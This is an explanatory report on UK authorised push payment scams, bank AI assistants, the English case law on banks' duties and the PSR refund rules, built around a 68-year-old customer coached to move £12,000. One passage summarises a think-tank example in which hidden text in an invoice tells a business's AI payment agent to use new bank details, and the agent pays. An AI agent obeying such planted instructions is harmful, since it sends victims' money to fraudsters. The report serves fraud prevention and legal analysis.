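# What a bank's AI assistant owes a customer who is about to be defrauded

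## How a bank's assistant comes to face a scam in progress

In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, someone deceives a bank customer into sending money to an account the customer does not control. The customer logs in, passes the security checks and orders the payment themselves, so it can look to the bank like any other transfer. One of the few clues may be what the customer tells the bank beforehand. Customers of several UK banks can now tell this to an assistant, a conversational AI system that the bank provides by text or voice. Any legal duty to the customer at that moment falls on the bank, since the assistant is software and has no duties of its own.

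UK Finance, the banking trade association, separates authorised push payment (APP) scams from unauthorised fraud in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). In unauthorised fraud, a third party moves the money without the account holder's permission, for example with stolen card details. Better identity checks help against that kind of theft but do little against an APP scam, because the real customer is making the payment.

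The two kinds of fraud together cost £659.5m in the first half of 2026, 8 per cent more than a year earlier, according to the association's half-year figures as reported in Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). APP scams accounted for £316m, up 22 per cent, in 138,345 cases. Unauthorised losses fell by 2 per cent to £343.5m, across 1.64 million incidents. The average APP case therefore cost about £2,280, roughly eleven times as much as the average unauthorised one.

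The 22 per cent rise seems to have come in the second half of 2025, and losses have stayed roughly level since. APP losses for the whole of that year were £576.4m, which implies about £317m in the second half. Figures for the longer trend also appear to conflict. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) put the monthly value of APP scams sent over Faster Payments, the UK system for near-instant bank transfers, about 21 per cent lower after October 2024 than in 2023. Much of the gap arises because Frontier Economics dates a scam to the day it happened, while the trade association dates it to the day the bank closed the case, and victims of investment scams can take years to realise what has happened. Frontier's data cover only the first year after October 2024, so they cannot show whether the 2026 figures reflect new scams or old ones coming to light.

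The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how banks and other financial firms treat their customers. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) oversees payment systems, including Faster Payments, and wrote the rules on refunding victims of APP fraud who pay through Faster Payments. The Financial Ombudsman Service (the Ombudsman) is an independent body that decides individual customers' complaints against firms.

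### The main types of scam

UK Finance sorts APP scams into eight types, in two groups. In "malicious redirection" scams, the customer means to pay someone genuine, but a criminal diverts the money. In "malicious payee" scams, the money reaches the person the customer meant to pay, who is a fraudster. The table lists the five types that matter most here, with averages calculated from UK Finance's 2025 totals.

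| Type | What the customer believes | Cases | Losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe account (a caller poses as the bank or the police) | Her money is in danger and must move to a "safe account" | 6,016 | £55.5m | £9,200 |
| Invoice | A builder, solicitor or supplier has new bank details | 2,305 | £41.3m | £17,900 |
| Purchase | The goods exist and will arrive | 175,809 | £118.1m | £670 |
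| Investment | The fund or asset is real and will pay a high return | 14,893 | £221.5m | £14,900 |
| Romance | Someone she met online, and loves, needs help | 6,335 | £39.2m | £6,200 |

The remaining types are advance fee scams, impersonation of other organisations such as utilities or government departments, and "CEO fraud" against businesses. In an advance fee scam, the victim pays a fee to release a larger sum, or pays a deposit for something that does not exist.

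Redirection scams fell from more than half of APP losses in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025, while losses to malicious payees rose by 35 per cent in 2025, to £437m. Banks have better tools against redirection, since a check on the payee's name or a well-placed warning can reveal that the money is going to the wrong person. UK Finance believes that a customer who trusts the payee, as the victim of an investment scam does, is likely to go ahead whatever the warning.

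Safe account scams and other impersonations of banks and police have become much rarer, and losses to them have fallen from £137.3m in 2021. UK Finance thinks advertising campaigns and in-app warnings are the likely cause. That may be right, but these scams would also have become rarer if criminals had moved to more profitable ones.

### From first contact to the last account

A scam begins outside the bank. According to UK Finance, 66 per cent of APP cases in 2025 started online and 17 per cent over phone networks. The phone cases tended to be larger and accounted for 28 per cent of losses, against 32 per cent for the online ones. These origins are based on victims' reports, and victims do not always know where a scam started. A wary customer may contact the bank at this stage to ask whether the caller works there. The scam is easiest to stop at this point, because she has not yet prepared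 anything.

Next comes persuasion, which can take a single phone call or, in a romance scam, months. UK Finance's *Half Year Fraud Report 2025* (2025) describes extensive contact with the victim on social media and other platforms, none of which banks can see. Any question the customer asks her bank during this period may sound routine, such as how to withdraw her savings early or how much the app will let her send in a day.

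Then she prepares the payment. She may move savings into her current account, add the fraudster's account as a new payee and, if the sum is large, ask for a higher payment limit. When she enters the payee's details, a service called Confirmation of Payee compares the name she typed with the name on the receiving account. The bank may ask what the money is for and show a warning. She is most likely to speak to the bank at this stage, since she now needs something from it.

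Once she confirms the payment, the money passes from her bank to the receiving bank, often into the account of a "mule", someone who receives or moves criminal money for others. Faster Payments carried 486,050 of the 519,433 APP scam payments that UK Finance counted in 2025. From the first mule, the money may go to what Frontier Economics calls a second-generation mule, an account funded by another mule instead of by the victim, and each transfer makes the money harder to trace.

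A customer who contacts the bank minutes after paying a fraudster may still be in time to recover some of the money. Banks share a platform on which one firm can alert another that it has received stolen money, and the receiving bank may be able to freeze whatever is still in the account. Fraudsters also often seek further payments. Romance scams involved 9.7 payments per case on average in 2025 and investment scams nearly four, so a customer who has already paid may be about to pay again.

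Victims made 79 per cent of APP scam payments in 2025 through mobile banking and about 1 per cent in a branch. Branch payments averaged nearly £6,800, compared with £735 for mobile payments, but mobile banking still accounted for £301.8m of losses and branches for £35.8m. Banks have also put their assistants in their mobile banking apps. UK Finance's figures show which channel victims paid through but not whether they used an assistant first, so the number who did is unknown.

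### What the assistants can do

The help an assistant can give a customer, or unwittingly give a fraudster, depends on the powers that the bank has attached to it.

Some assistants only answer questions. NatWest Group is testing one such feature, Spending Chat, which lets a limited number of customers ask about their recent spending in ordinary language. It is part of Cora, the group's nine-year-old digital assistant, which handled 12.9 million conversations with retail customers in 2025, according to NatWest Group's *Succeeding with customers through tech, data and AI*. An assistant of this kind cannot move money or alter an account, but it can still tell a customer where in the app to raise her limit.

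Other assistants can change settings or prepare a payment for the customer to approve. Cora has some of these powers too, so it is better to distinguish between powers than between products. At Ulster Bank, a NatWest brand, Cora can help update a customer's address or phone number and cancel a lost card. Revolut began rolling out its assistant, AIR, to UK customers in April (Revolut, 2026). AIR can answer questions about spending, freeze a card and set card controls.

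The most powerful assistants act within limits the customer has set beforehand, without asking again each time. *Starling launches UK’s first Agentic AI financial assistant* (2026) describes an assistant that partly works this way. A customer who opts in can ask it how much to save each month for a holiday and have it set up automatic transfers into a "Space", a pot of money within her own account. Because the money stays in her account, a fraudster has little to gain from these transfers. Starling also mentions organising bill payments, but does not specify whether the assistant can pay somebody new.

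An agent that can pay outsiders raises a harder problem. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, by Arzu Abbasova, was published by the defence and security think tank RUSI in December 2026. It imagines a small business that lets an AI agent settle routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text telling the agent to use new bank details, and the agent pays. Nobody has deceived the owner, who never saw the payment, but the owner gave the agent authority to pay invoices, and UK law allows consent in advance. Abbasova concludes that such a payment fits neither the protections for unauthorised payments nor the refund rules for APP scams, which refer to the deception of a consumer. The agent in this example need not come from a bank, but the same problem would arise if a bank gave its own assistant that authority.

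Banks have also begun using their assistants to deal with fraud. A Starling customer can type "I think I've been scammed" and get information on what the bank can do. The business version flags warning signs of a scam, according to Starling Bank's *Starling launches agentic AI assistant for business* (2026). NatWest Group plans to let customers report and resolve fraud cases in conversation with its assistant, Cora. These descriptions come from the banks themselves and are not evidence of how well the tools work.

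### A request to send £12,000

A 68-year-old customer asks her bank's assistant to raise her payment limit so that she can send £12,000 to a new payee. A caller has told her that her account is compromised and that she must move her money to keep it safe. The caller has also told her to say the money is for building work if the bank asks.

This is a safe account scam, and the sum is somewhat above the average for its type. The building work is a cover story, a false reason for the payment that the fraudster has told the customer to give the bank. UK Finance describes criminals who pose as police officers and recruit the victim into a fake undercover operation against suspected fraud at a branch. A customer who believes such a story thinks she is protecting her money by misleading the staff.

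The bank holds a lot of information that it could give the assistant. It has her age, balance and payment history, which shows whether she has ever sent a sum like this before. It knows that the payee is new and that £12,000 is over her limit. If she has entered the payee's details, it also has a Confirmation of Payee result. It has her messages in the chat too, including any mention of the building work. How much of this reaches the assistant is a design decision. Revolut, for instance, restricts AIR to data that customers can already see in the app, such as their transactions, investments and cards. On a strict reading, that design would keep a fraud score calculated elsewhere in the bank out of the conversation.

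The assistant lacks the facts that would settle the matter. It has no access to the phone call, which may still be going on while the customer types, and no record of what the caller said. It cannot tell who really controls the receiving account or whether the builder exists. UK Finance mentions a scheme called Scams Signal, through which mobile networks send banks signals in real time. These could give the assistant some of the missing information if the bank passed them on.

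The ordinary checks may not help much either. If the caller has given her the mule's real name, with some explanation for it, Confirmation of Payee will return a match. A warning chosen to fit her stated purpose will be about dishonest builders, and she will ignore it because she knows that no builder is involved. Another customer of 68, with a leaking roof and an honest roofer, could send the same request in the same words, and interfering with that payment would be a false alarm.

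She has not ordered the payment yet. All she has asked for is a higher limit, which leaves the bank several things it could have the assistant do:

- raise the limit, or explain how she can raise it herself;
- show a general warning about scams and then raise it;
- ask about the payment, for example how she found the builder, where the bank details came from, and whether anyone has told her what to say;
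- leave the limit where it is, with or without giving a reason;
- hand the conversation over to a trained member of staff, who can question her further and call the police if need be.

All but the first are interventions, meaning steps a bank takes to test or stop a payment before it leaves. An assistant that can't change her limit has fewer of these options, but the fraudster is no worse off if it directs her to the page in the app where she can change it herself.

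## What the courts require of a bank when its own customer orders the payment

If the 68-year-old customer gets her higher limit and orders the £12,000 payment, the bank's basic duty in English law is to send it. That duty comes from her contract with the bank, as judges have interpreted such contracts since the nineteenth century. The leading case is now the UK Supreme Court's *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023), which arose from a safe account scam much like hers but far larger.

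### The mandate

Money in a current account belongs to the bank, which owes the customer the same amount. The bank repays this debt by returning money to her or by paying other people on her orders. When it pays others, it acts as her agent. In law, the mandate is the set of terms on which she authorises the bank to pay.

A bank has a strict duty to keep to its customer's mandate. It cannot debit her account for a payment she did not authorise. If her account is in credit and her instruction is clear, the bank must carry it out promptly, and whether the payment is wise is for her to decide.

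There are a few exceptions, mostly for payments that would break the law, such as a transfer that would be a money laundering offence. A reasonable fear of liability is not enough to justify refusing a payment unless the contract says so. Lord Leggatt, who gave the judgment in *Philipp*, cited a New Zealand bank that refused a payment because it believed it would be assisting a breach of trust. There was no evidence of wrongdoing, so the bank had no defence when its customer sued, however reasonable its belief. A bank that stops an honest roofer's payment on suspicion alone takes a similar risk, unless its terms protect it.

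A bank must also use reasonable care and skill, but only where the contract leaves it some choice about what to do. In a 1926 case, a customer sent a telegram to stop a cheque, giving the right payee and amount but the wrong cheque number. The Court of Appeal held that the bank should have asked what he meant. The House of Lords found no breach on the facts but did not question the duty to ask.

### Quincecare and the dishonest agent

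Victims of APP scams have tried to build on this duty of care, using *Barclays Bank v Quincecare*, which Mr Justice Steyn decided in 1988 (reported in 1992). Barclays had agreed to lend a company, Quincecare, the money to buy four chemist shops. The company's chairman stole the loan by having it sent to a firm of solicitors, which passed it on to an account in the United States on his instructions. When Barclays sued for repayment, the company argued that the bank should never have followed the chairman's order.

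Steyn thought the bank had two conflicting duties, to pay promptly and to take care. As a compromise, he ruled that a bank must withhold a payment while it has reasonable grounds to think, even without proof, that the person who ordered it is stealing from the company. Nothing in the chairman's history should have made Barclays suspicious, so the bank won.

In *Quincecare*, the person who gave the order was robbing the customer. In an APP scam, the customer gives the order herself.

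### The Philipps and their £700,000

In February 2018 someone claiming to work for the FCA alongside the National Crime Agency contacted Dr Robin Philipp. The caller said there was a fraud inside HSBC and Tilney, an investment firm that held much of Dr Philipp's savings. Over a series of calls, Dr Philipp and his wife Fiona came to believe they had to move their money to "safe accounts".

A police officer visited on 5 March to warn them that she believed they were being defrauded. The fraudster had persuaded them not to cooperate with the police, and one of his calls appeared to come from her mobile number. The same day, Dr Philipp had £950,000 moved from Tilney to his wife's account at Barclays.

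The couple went to a Barclays branch on 10 March, where Mrs Philipp ordered a £400,000 transfer to a company's account in the United Arab Emirates. Her husband falsely told the cashier that he had dealt with the company before. Three days later she ordered a £300,000 transfer to a second company there. Barclays phoned her before each transfer, and she confirmed it each time. She says the bank gave her no scam warnings and asked no safeguarding questions. Barclays does not accept this, as the Court of Appeal noted in *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2022), and the appeals did not settle the point.

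The police alerted Barclays on 16 March, and the bank froze the account. When Mrs Philipp tried to send another £250,000 on 19 March, the couple rang the fraud department and claimed they would lose a contract if the money did not go that day. They accepted that they had been defrauded only after a third police visit, and told the bank on 27 March. Barclays did not try to recall the £700,000 until at least 31 May, and recovered nothing.

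Mrs Philipp sued, arguing that Barclays should not have carried out her orders if it had reasonable grounds for believing that she was being defrauded. A High Court judge dismissed the claim without a trial in 2021, but the Court of Appeal revived it the following year. Lord Justice Birss reasoned that *Quincecare* did not depend on the order coming from a dishonest agent, because a bank's duty to pay can conflict with its duty to take care whoever gives the order. He held only that a duty to victims of APP scams was possible in principle, and that a court should decide at trial, with evidence about banking practice, whether one arose.

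### Why the Supreme Court disagreed

All five Supreme Court justices rejected that view in July 2023. Lord Leggatt accepted that the Court of Appeal had followed Steyn's method logically, but he thought the method was wrong because it tried to resolve a conflict between the bank's duty to obey and its duty of care that did not exist. The duty of care concerns how the bank carries out an order, or finds out what the order is, and cannot be a reason for disobeying a clear one.

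Lord Leggatt also objected to Steyn weighing policy considerations. A court deciding what a contract requires asks what the parties agreed, or must be taken to have agreed. Whether banks should bear the losses of APP victims is a question for regulators, government and Parliament.

He still considered the *Quincecare* rule sound, because a company that lets its chairman sign payment orders does not authorise him to steal from it. An order given for that purpose is not really the company's order, and a bank that sees signs of dishonesty has to check before relying on it. Mrs Philipp's order was plainly her own, so the bank did not have to check whether she had authorised it.

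Her lawyers replied that she never "really intended" to pay criminals. Lord Leggatt thought they were confusing a mistaken intention with no intention. She meant to send the money, although she would not have sent it if she had known the truth. The deception gave her a claim against the fraudster but left her instruction to the bank valid.

The judgment is a ruling on contract law, so better scam detection would not create the duty Mrs Philipp argued for.

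### What a customer can still argue

The *Quincecare* duty still applies when someone other than the customer gives the order, including when one holder of a joint account acts against the other. Similar reasoning applies if the bank has reason to believe that a customer lacks the mental capacity to manage her money, though being 68 is not evidence of that. The threshold is high even when an agent gives the order. In *Moorwand v Hamblin*, scam victims sued a payment firm in the name of the company whose account had received their money, because an impostor had been giving the company's orders. The Court of Appeal upheld the trial judge's finding that the firm had not been on notice. Simmons & Simmons' *Court of Appeal reinstates decision of no breach of Quincecare duty* (2026) notes that the judges left open how far the duty extends to electronic payments made with no human involved.

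A more promising argument concerns information that the bank has and the customer lacks. An Australian judge held in 1978 that a bank should not carry out an order if a reasonable banker would know that the customer, if she knew what the bank knew, would not want it carried out. Lord Leggatt did not decide whether that is English law, but he said that if the police, for example, gave a bank reliable information that an order resulted from fraud, it might be right to tell the customer and check with her before paying. The size and destination of a payment do not count as such information, because she already knows them.

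For a bank with an assistant, much may depend on where a fraud warning comes from. A high risk score based on the sum and the new payee adds little to what the customer already knows. The bank would be in a weaker position if its assistant raised the limit when the bank had a report from another bank that the receiving account belonged to a mule. A customer could argue this, but it is not an established right.

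Banks may also write their own exceptions into their terms. Barclays' terms let it refuse a payment it reasonably thought was connected to fraud, which protected it when it blocked the third transfer. Without that term, Mrs Philipp might have been able to sue if the refusal had caused her loss. But the Supreme Court held that having a right to refuse was "obviously not the same as being under a duty" to do so.

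### A duty to get the money back

One part of Mrs Philipp's claim survived. When she reported the fraud on 27 March 2018, the bank arguably should have asked whether she wanted the payments recalled, and then acted on her answer. Lord Leggatt thought the chance of recovering anything was slim but left that question for trial. Before that date, the bank had no authority to recall payments she still wanted to go through.

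Later claimants have tried to widen this "duty to retrieve". The company CCP Graduate School sent £415,909.67 from its NatWest account to a fraudster's account at Santander in 15 payments during September and October 2016. Only £5.39 remained by the close of 20 October, and Santander stopped the account the next morning after a warning from Lloyds. In 2024 Master Brown, a judge who handles the early stages of High Court cases, dismissed the claim against NatWest but allowed the retrieval claim against Santander to continue. He noted that banks already help one another freeze stolen money by offering indemnities, which cover any liability the freezing bank incurs to its own customer.

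In *Santander UK Plc v CCP Graduate School Limited* (2025), Mrs Justice Eady in the High Court overturned the Santander part of that decision. She held that a duty to retrieve, if one exists, comes from the bank's contract with its own customer. Santander had no contract with CCP, and a voluntary practice among banks did not create a legal obligation. A victim's retrieval claim therefore has to be against the bank that sent her money.

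Even that claim is limited. *High Court Finds "Retrieval Duty" Arguable Against Sending Bank* (Bushell, 2025) reports that in *Barclay-Ross v Starling Bank*, the court accepted that a sending bank arguably has a duty to retrieve the money. The customer could claim only for the lost chance of recovering her money, not for distress. RPC's *Payment fraud* reports that claims against Starling and Revolut have since been discontinued or settled, so no court has yet decided at trial whether the duty exists.

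### If the assistant says the payee "looks fine"

*Philipp* concerned a bank that carried out its customer's instructions. A bank that answers a customer's questions may owe her a further duty under the law of negligent misstatement.

The leading case is *Hedley Byrne v Heller*, which the House of Lords decided in 1963. An advertising agency wanted to know whether a client was creditworthy, and the client's bank gave a favourable reference. The client failed, and the agency lost money. The judges held that someone who takes responsibility for a statement, knowing that another person will reasonably rely on it, can be liable if the statement is careless. The agency still lost the case because the bank had given its reference "without responsibility".

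The speaker must also have some idea who will rely on the statement. The law firm Mishcon de Reya describes a later case in which a bank gave a reference to a company, Burlington, without knowing that Burlington was acting for the Playboy Club, and so owed the club no duty. A bank meets this requirement when a customer is logged in to its app, because it knows who she is.

Suppose the customer asks the assistant about the new payee, and the bank has only matched the payee's name to the account. The assistant could accurately reply that the name matches the account. Replying that the payee "looks fine" would claim too much, because she could take it to mean that the bank has checked for fraud, and she could say that she relied on it.

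The bank could hardly defend itself by saying that software produced the words. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* is a July 2026 statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led legal group. As the law firm Freshfields summarises it, liability is more likely where a firm presents a chatbot as communicating on its behalf, and the carelessness may lie in how people designed, tested or deployed the system. A bank might be careless in that way if it lets its assistant give opinions on payees without access to the bank's fraud data. The standard of care to expect of such a system is a separate and harder question.

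*Philipp* probably does not prevent a claim that a bank gave its customer false reassurance. Lord Leggatt said that a bank's duty in negligence is no wider than its duty in contract, but he was discussing how a bank carries out orders, and a bank can carry out an order without giving the customer false reassurance.

A disclaimer might help the bank, as it did in *Hedley Byrne*. Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law part 2* advises firms to tell users that a chatbot is AI and may be wrong. But under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, an unfair term does not bind a consumer, and a small-print warning would be hard to reconcile with an app that invites customers to ask about scams.

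The cover story is a bigger obstacle. If the customer has said the money is for building work, the assistant's answer will be about paying a builder, and she knows that there is no builder. The bank would argue that she could not reasonably rely on an answer to a question she had based on a false story, or at least that a court should reduce her damages. She would also have to prove that a different answer would have stopped her, and the Philipps carried on even after a police officer had told them the truth.

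### Moffatt v Air Canada

A Canadian customer has already won a case over a chatbot's answer. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page stating the opposite, and the airline refused the refund.

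In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot provided. Christopher Rivers of the Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers did not have to check one part of it against another. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

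The decision does not bind any English court. It comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, which decided the case on written submissions. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked. The legal academic Steve Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. An English judge could still find the tribunal's reasoning persuasive, but the Taskforce's statement, which is also not binding, deals directly with English law.

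The Air Canada case also differs from the "looks fine" example because the airline's chatbot misstated its own policy, which the airline could easily have checked. The nearest equivalent at a bank would be an assistant that wrongly told a customer that a caller worked for the bank. An opinion about a stranger's account is inherently less certain, and it is harder to prove that the bank was careless in giving it.

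### What the customer with £12,000 could claim

The bank's terms determine whether she gets the higher limit, and the common law does not require the bank to question her first. Once the limit allows the payment and she orders it, the bank must pay unless its terms or one of the narrow exceptions let it refuse. Her age, the new payee and the unusual sum would not make the bank liable for obeying her.

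Her position improves if the bank knew something important about the receiving account that she did not, though that argument is untested in England. She might also have a claim if the assistant gave her a careless assurance, but the building-work story would badly weaken that claim. If the assistant only explained how to raise the limit and said nothing about the payee, she would have no false statement to complain of, so the common law gives a bank some reason to keep its assistant from commenting on payees.

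If she reports the scam after paying, she can argue that the bank should promptly seek her instructions and try to recall the money. If the bank delayed, and a prompt recall would have had a one-in-four chance of recovering the full £12,000, her claim would be worth about £3,000. She could sue the fraudster for the full £12,000 if she could find him. Her best hope of a refund from a bank would be the statutory reimbursement rules.

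## Who bears the loss under the UK reimbursement rules

Lord Leggatt left it to Parliament and the regulators to decide who should bear scam victims' losses, and banks now have to refund most of those losses. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 required the PSR to create a refund rule for Faster Payments. Since 7 October 2024, a bank whose customer reports an APP scam must refund her, within limits, even if it did nothing wrong in sending the money. It can then claim half of the refund from the bank that received the money.

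Pay.UK, which operates Faster Payments, maintains the detailed rules in the *FPS Reimbursement Rules* (2026). The Payment Systems Regulator also required banks to write the right to a refund into their terms by 9 April 2025, as its *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025) explains. A customer can therefore sue for her refund under her contract, which Mrs Philipp could not do.

### Which payments count

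The rules protect individuals, very small businesses ("microenterprises") and charities. They cover only payments from one UK account to another that the customer does not control, where the recipient or the purpose is not what she intended. Every type of APP scam can qualify. The Bank of England applies nearly identical rules to CHAPS, a system for large or urgent transfers.

International payments do not qualify, so Mrs Philipp would still have no claim under these rules. The rules also exclude cash, cheques, payments for an unlawful purpose and payments involving credit unions. They may also exclude transfers between two customers of the same bank, because these need not pass through Faster Payments. The Payment Systems Regulator's *PSR APP scams PSP information sheet* tells banks that cover such transfers less generously to make this clear to customers.

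The rules also exclude disputes with genuine traders. If a real roofer takes £12,000 and does the job badly, the customer has to pursue him for breach of contract, whereas a man who only pretended to be a roofer has committed an APP scam.

In safe account scams, reimbursement depends partly on who controls the receiving account. An account in the customer's own name still counts as outside her control if she cannot get into it and make payments from it. If she moves £12,000 to an account she controls at a second bank and then sends it to the fraudster, only the second transfer qualifies, so the second bank and the fraudster's bank share the refund. The first bank pays nothing, even if its assistant was the only one she talked to about the money. Many cryptocurrency scams fall outside the rules because the customer pays into her own account at an exchange and the fraudster takes the money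 from there as cryptocurrency.

### From report to refund

The customer has 13 months from her last payment to report the scam to her bank. Her bank must alert the receiving bank within two business hours, and the receiving bank has up to three business days to send any evidence. Her bank alone then decides the claim, and it has five business days from the report to pay.

The bank may pause the time limit on a claim while it waits for information, such as whether the customer was vulnerable. It must still decide by the end of the 35th business day, about seven weeks after her report. Firms resolved 82 per cent of claims within five days in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's dashboard (2026).

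The refund covers the whole loss up to £85,000 per claim, less an excess of up to £100 if the bank chooses to apply one. There is no minimum claim, but a customer who loses £80 on fake concert tickets can get nothing back if the bank applies the excess. Frontier Economics found that more than 99 per cent of reimbursable claims were below the £85,000 cap.

The PSR split the cost equally because receiving banks provide the accounts that fraudsters use and previously had little financial reason to look for those accounts. Both banks now gain if either stops the payment.

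The bank cannot deduct an excess from a vulnerable customer's reimbursement or refuse her claim for carelessness, although the £85,000 cap still applies. She counts as vulnerable only if her circumstances materially affected her ability to protect herself from this particular scam, so being 68 is not enough in itself. A recent bereavement might be enough if it left her less able to question what the caller told her. Banks apply this test very differently. Frontier Economics found that the share of claims in which they identified a vulnerable customer ranged from 2 to 38 per cent across banks.

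### The consumer standard of caution

The Payment Systems Regulator's *The Consumer Standard of Caution Exception* (2023) lists four things that a bank can expect of its customer. She should:

- have regard to interventions by her bank, the police or the National Crime Agency;
- report the scam promptly once she knows or suspects it;
- answer reasonable and proportionate requests for information about her claim;
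- let the bank report the scam to the police, or report it herself if the bank asks.

A bank can refuse a refund on this ground only if it proves that she failed to meet one of the four requirements through gross negligence. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) defines this as a "significant degree of carelessness", which is harder for the bank to prove than ordinary negligence. *PSR APP Scams engagement Session 5* (2024), a slide deck for firms, used "very significant", but the regulator's 2025 statement uses only "significant".

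Banks may not add to the list through their terms and conditions. For example, a bank could not require customers to have told its assistant the truth to get a refund. A cover story also does not breach the duty to provide information, because that duty concerns questions the bank asks after the customer has made a claim. If she told the assistant that the money was for building work, the bank would still have to show that she disregarded an intervention. Having been coached by a fraudster might even help her, since it is evidence of how much influence he had.

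The consumer group Which? wanted the exception to apply only if the bank had met its own obligations and the customer's lapse had contributed significantly to the scam payment. The PSR's text contains neither condition. In principle, a bank could refuse to reimburse a customer whose only lapse was being grossly negligent in reporting the scam late, even if the money had become unrecoverable within minutes.

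### How specific a warning must be

Most disputes about caution are likely to concern warnings. Under the Payment Systems Regulator's *The Consumer Standard of Caution Exception Guidance* (2023), an intervention must be specific to the consumer, the scam and the transaction, and must convey how likely the bank thinks the payment is to be a scam. The bank must actively draw a written warning to the customer's attention, so a page on its website does not count. A standard message that appears with most payments of the same type does not count either.

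Suppose the customer with £12,000 sees this warning before she pays: "Fraudsters can be very convincing. Make sure you know who you are paying." It could apply to almost any payment and gives her no idea how worried the bank is about hers. If she goes ahead, the bank cannot use the warning to refuse her a refund.

Suppose the bank writes: "We think your £12,000 payment to J. Carter is very likely to be a safe account scam. No bank or police officer will ask you to move money to protect it, or to give us a false reason for a payment." If the customer ignores this message, the bank has an argument for refusing the refund, because it identified the payment and the scam and told her how likely the scam was.

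A customer who pays after a good warning is not automatically grossly negligent, so the bank might still lose that argument. It has to consider how specific and certain its warning was, how complex the scam was, and whether the customer was under the fraudster's influence. The standard requires her to "have regard" to a warning, which means taking it into account before deciding. A customer who thought about the warning and then believed the caller's explanation may therefore have met the standard. If she has fallen for similar scams before, the bank should, under the guidance, consider whether she is vulnerable before it calls her careless.

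A strong warning followed by immediate payment is a less secure defence for the bank than it may look. A tentative warning is weak evidence against the customer, but a bank that told her the payment was "very likely" a scam will have to explain why it sent the money. The guidance expects the bank to ask whether it should have paused or stopped the payment. Even when a bank discusses a payment with the customer personally, it cannot hand her all the responsibility for judging the risk.

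### Whether an assistant's message could qualify

The guidance dates from December 2023 and does not mention assistants. It lets firms choose how to intervene and does not rule out a chat message. An intervention can also come before the customer orders the payment. A warning from the assistant when she asks for a higher limit could count, provided it concerns that particular payment. That would be hard to show if she had not yet said whom she was paying.

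The assistant would also need to see the bank's risk assessment. If the bank's fraud systems score a payment as highly suspicious but the assistant cannot see the score, its message is unlikely to convey how serious the bank considers the risk.

A customer in a safe account scam might say she is paying a builder because the fraudster told her to. A detailed warning about dishonest builders would then match her cover story but not the scam. The bank could say that it tailored the warning to the only facts she gave it. She would answer that banks know fraudsters coach their victims, and that the guidance calls for a warning specific to the scam. The burden of proof is on the bank. The bank would do better if its assistant asked whether anyone had told her what to say, and described safe account scams whatever reason she gave for the payment.

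A chat gives the bank an exact record of what it told the customer, which helps when the bank has to prove its case. But the record also includes everything else the assistant wrote. If the assistant warned her about a likely scam and then explained how to raise her limit, the bank would struggle to show that it had conveyed a serious risk.

### The £12,000 claim in figures

In this example, the customer sent the £12,000 in one Faster Payment and reported it the next day, and neither bank has recovered any of it. The table shows who bears the loss.

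| How the bank treats her | Refund | Customer's loss | Sending bank's cost | Receiving bank's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer, full excess | £11,900 | £100 | £5,950 | £5,950 |
| Ordinary customer, no excess | £12,000 | £0 | £6,050 | £5,950 |
| Vulnerable customer | £12,000 | £0 | £6,000 | £6,000 |
| Grossly negligent and not vulnerable | £0 | £12,000 | £0 | £0 |

A sending bank that chooses to waive the £100 excess bears the full cost of doing so, because the rules calculate the receiving bank's half as if the customer had borne the excess. The sending bank cannot apply the excess to a vulnerable customer, and the Payment Systems Regulator's *Policy clarifications* confirm that the receiving bank must then pay half of the full amount.

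If the receiving bank later recovered all £12,000 in the first case, each bank would get back its £5,950 and the customer her £100. Full recovery is unusual. Sending banks recovered 16 per cent of the value of reimbursable claims, according to Frontier Economics.

These sums give the sending bank a reason to intervene. If the bank thinks the payment has a one in ten chance of being a scam, letting it through costs the bank £595 on average, excluding the cost of handling any claim.

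The bank may also have a financial reason to reject doubtful claims. Accepting the customer's claim would cost it £5,950. If it rejects the claim and the Ombudsman later orders a full refund, it has to pay the whole £12,000, because the receiving bank owes nothing once the claim has closed. On those figures alone, rejection is cheaper unless the bank expects to end up paying in about half of such cases or more. Some customers will never complain. Frontier found that, for most firms, complaints to the Ombudsman amounted to only 1 or 2 per cent of all claims. The share must be higher among customers whose claims failed, since most claims succeed.

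### What happened in the first year

The PSR commissioned Frontier Economics to evaluate the rules, and the results came out in July 2026. The rules took effect for every firm on the same day, so Frontier had no unaffected group for comparison. It compared losses before and after that date, and checked whether the firms with the most to lose had changed the most. It used monthly data from 23 firms that together handle 95 per cent of Faster Payments, as well as 25 interviews and a small survey.

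Frontier compared April to December 2023, before firms had begun preparing for the final rules, with the year from October 2024. Victims had not yet reported all the recent scams, so for both periods it counted only losses reported within six months. After adjusting for the summer peak, it found the 21 per cent fall in average monthly losses, equivalent to £73m a year. Losses fell from £181 to £116 for every £1m sent.

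The firms with the worst records improved most. The five that had received the most scam money relative to their total payments cut that rate by 52 to 94 per cent, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23 per cent. One firm told Frontier that the prospect of paying refunds had led its chief executive to review its fraud controls. It then built new detection models and began holding riskier payments.

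This is fairly good evidence that the rules had an effect, but it does not show how large the effect was. Firms with exceptionally high fraud in one period will often do better in the next, whatever the rules. Some were also catching up with banks that already had stronger controls, and more firms adopted Confirmation of Payee during those years. But fraud might have grown without the rules, in which case 21 per cent is too low an estimate of their effect.

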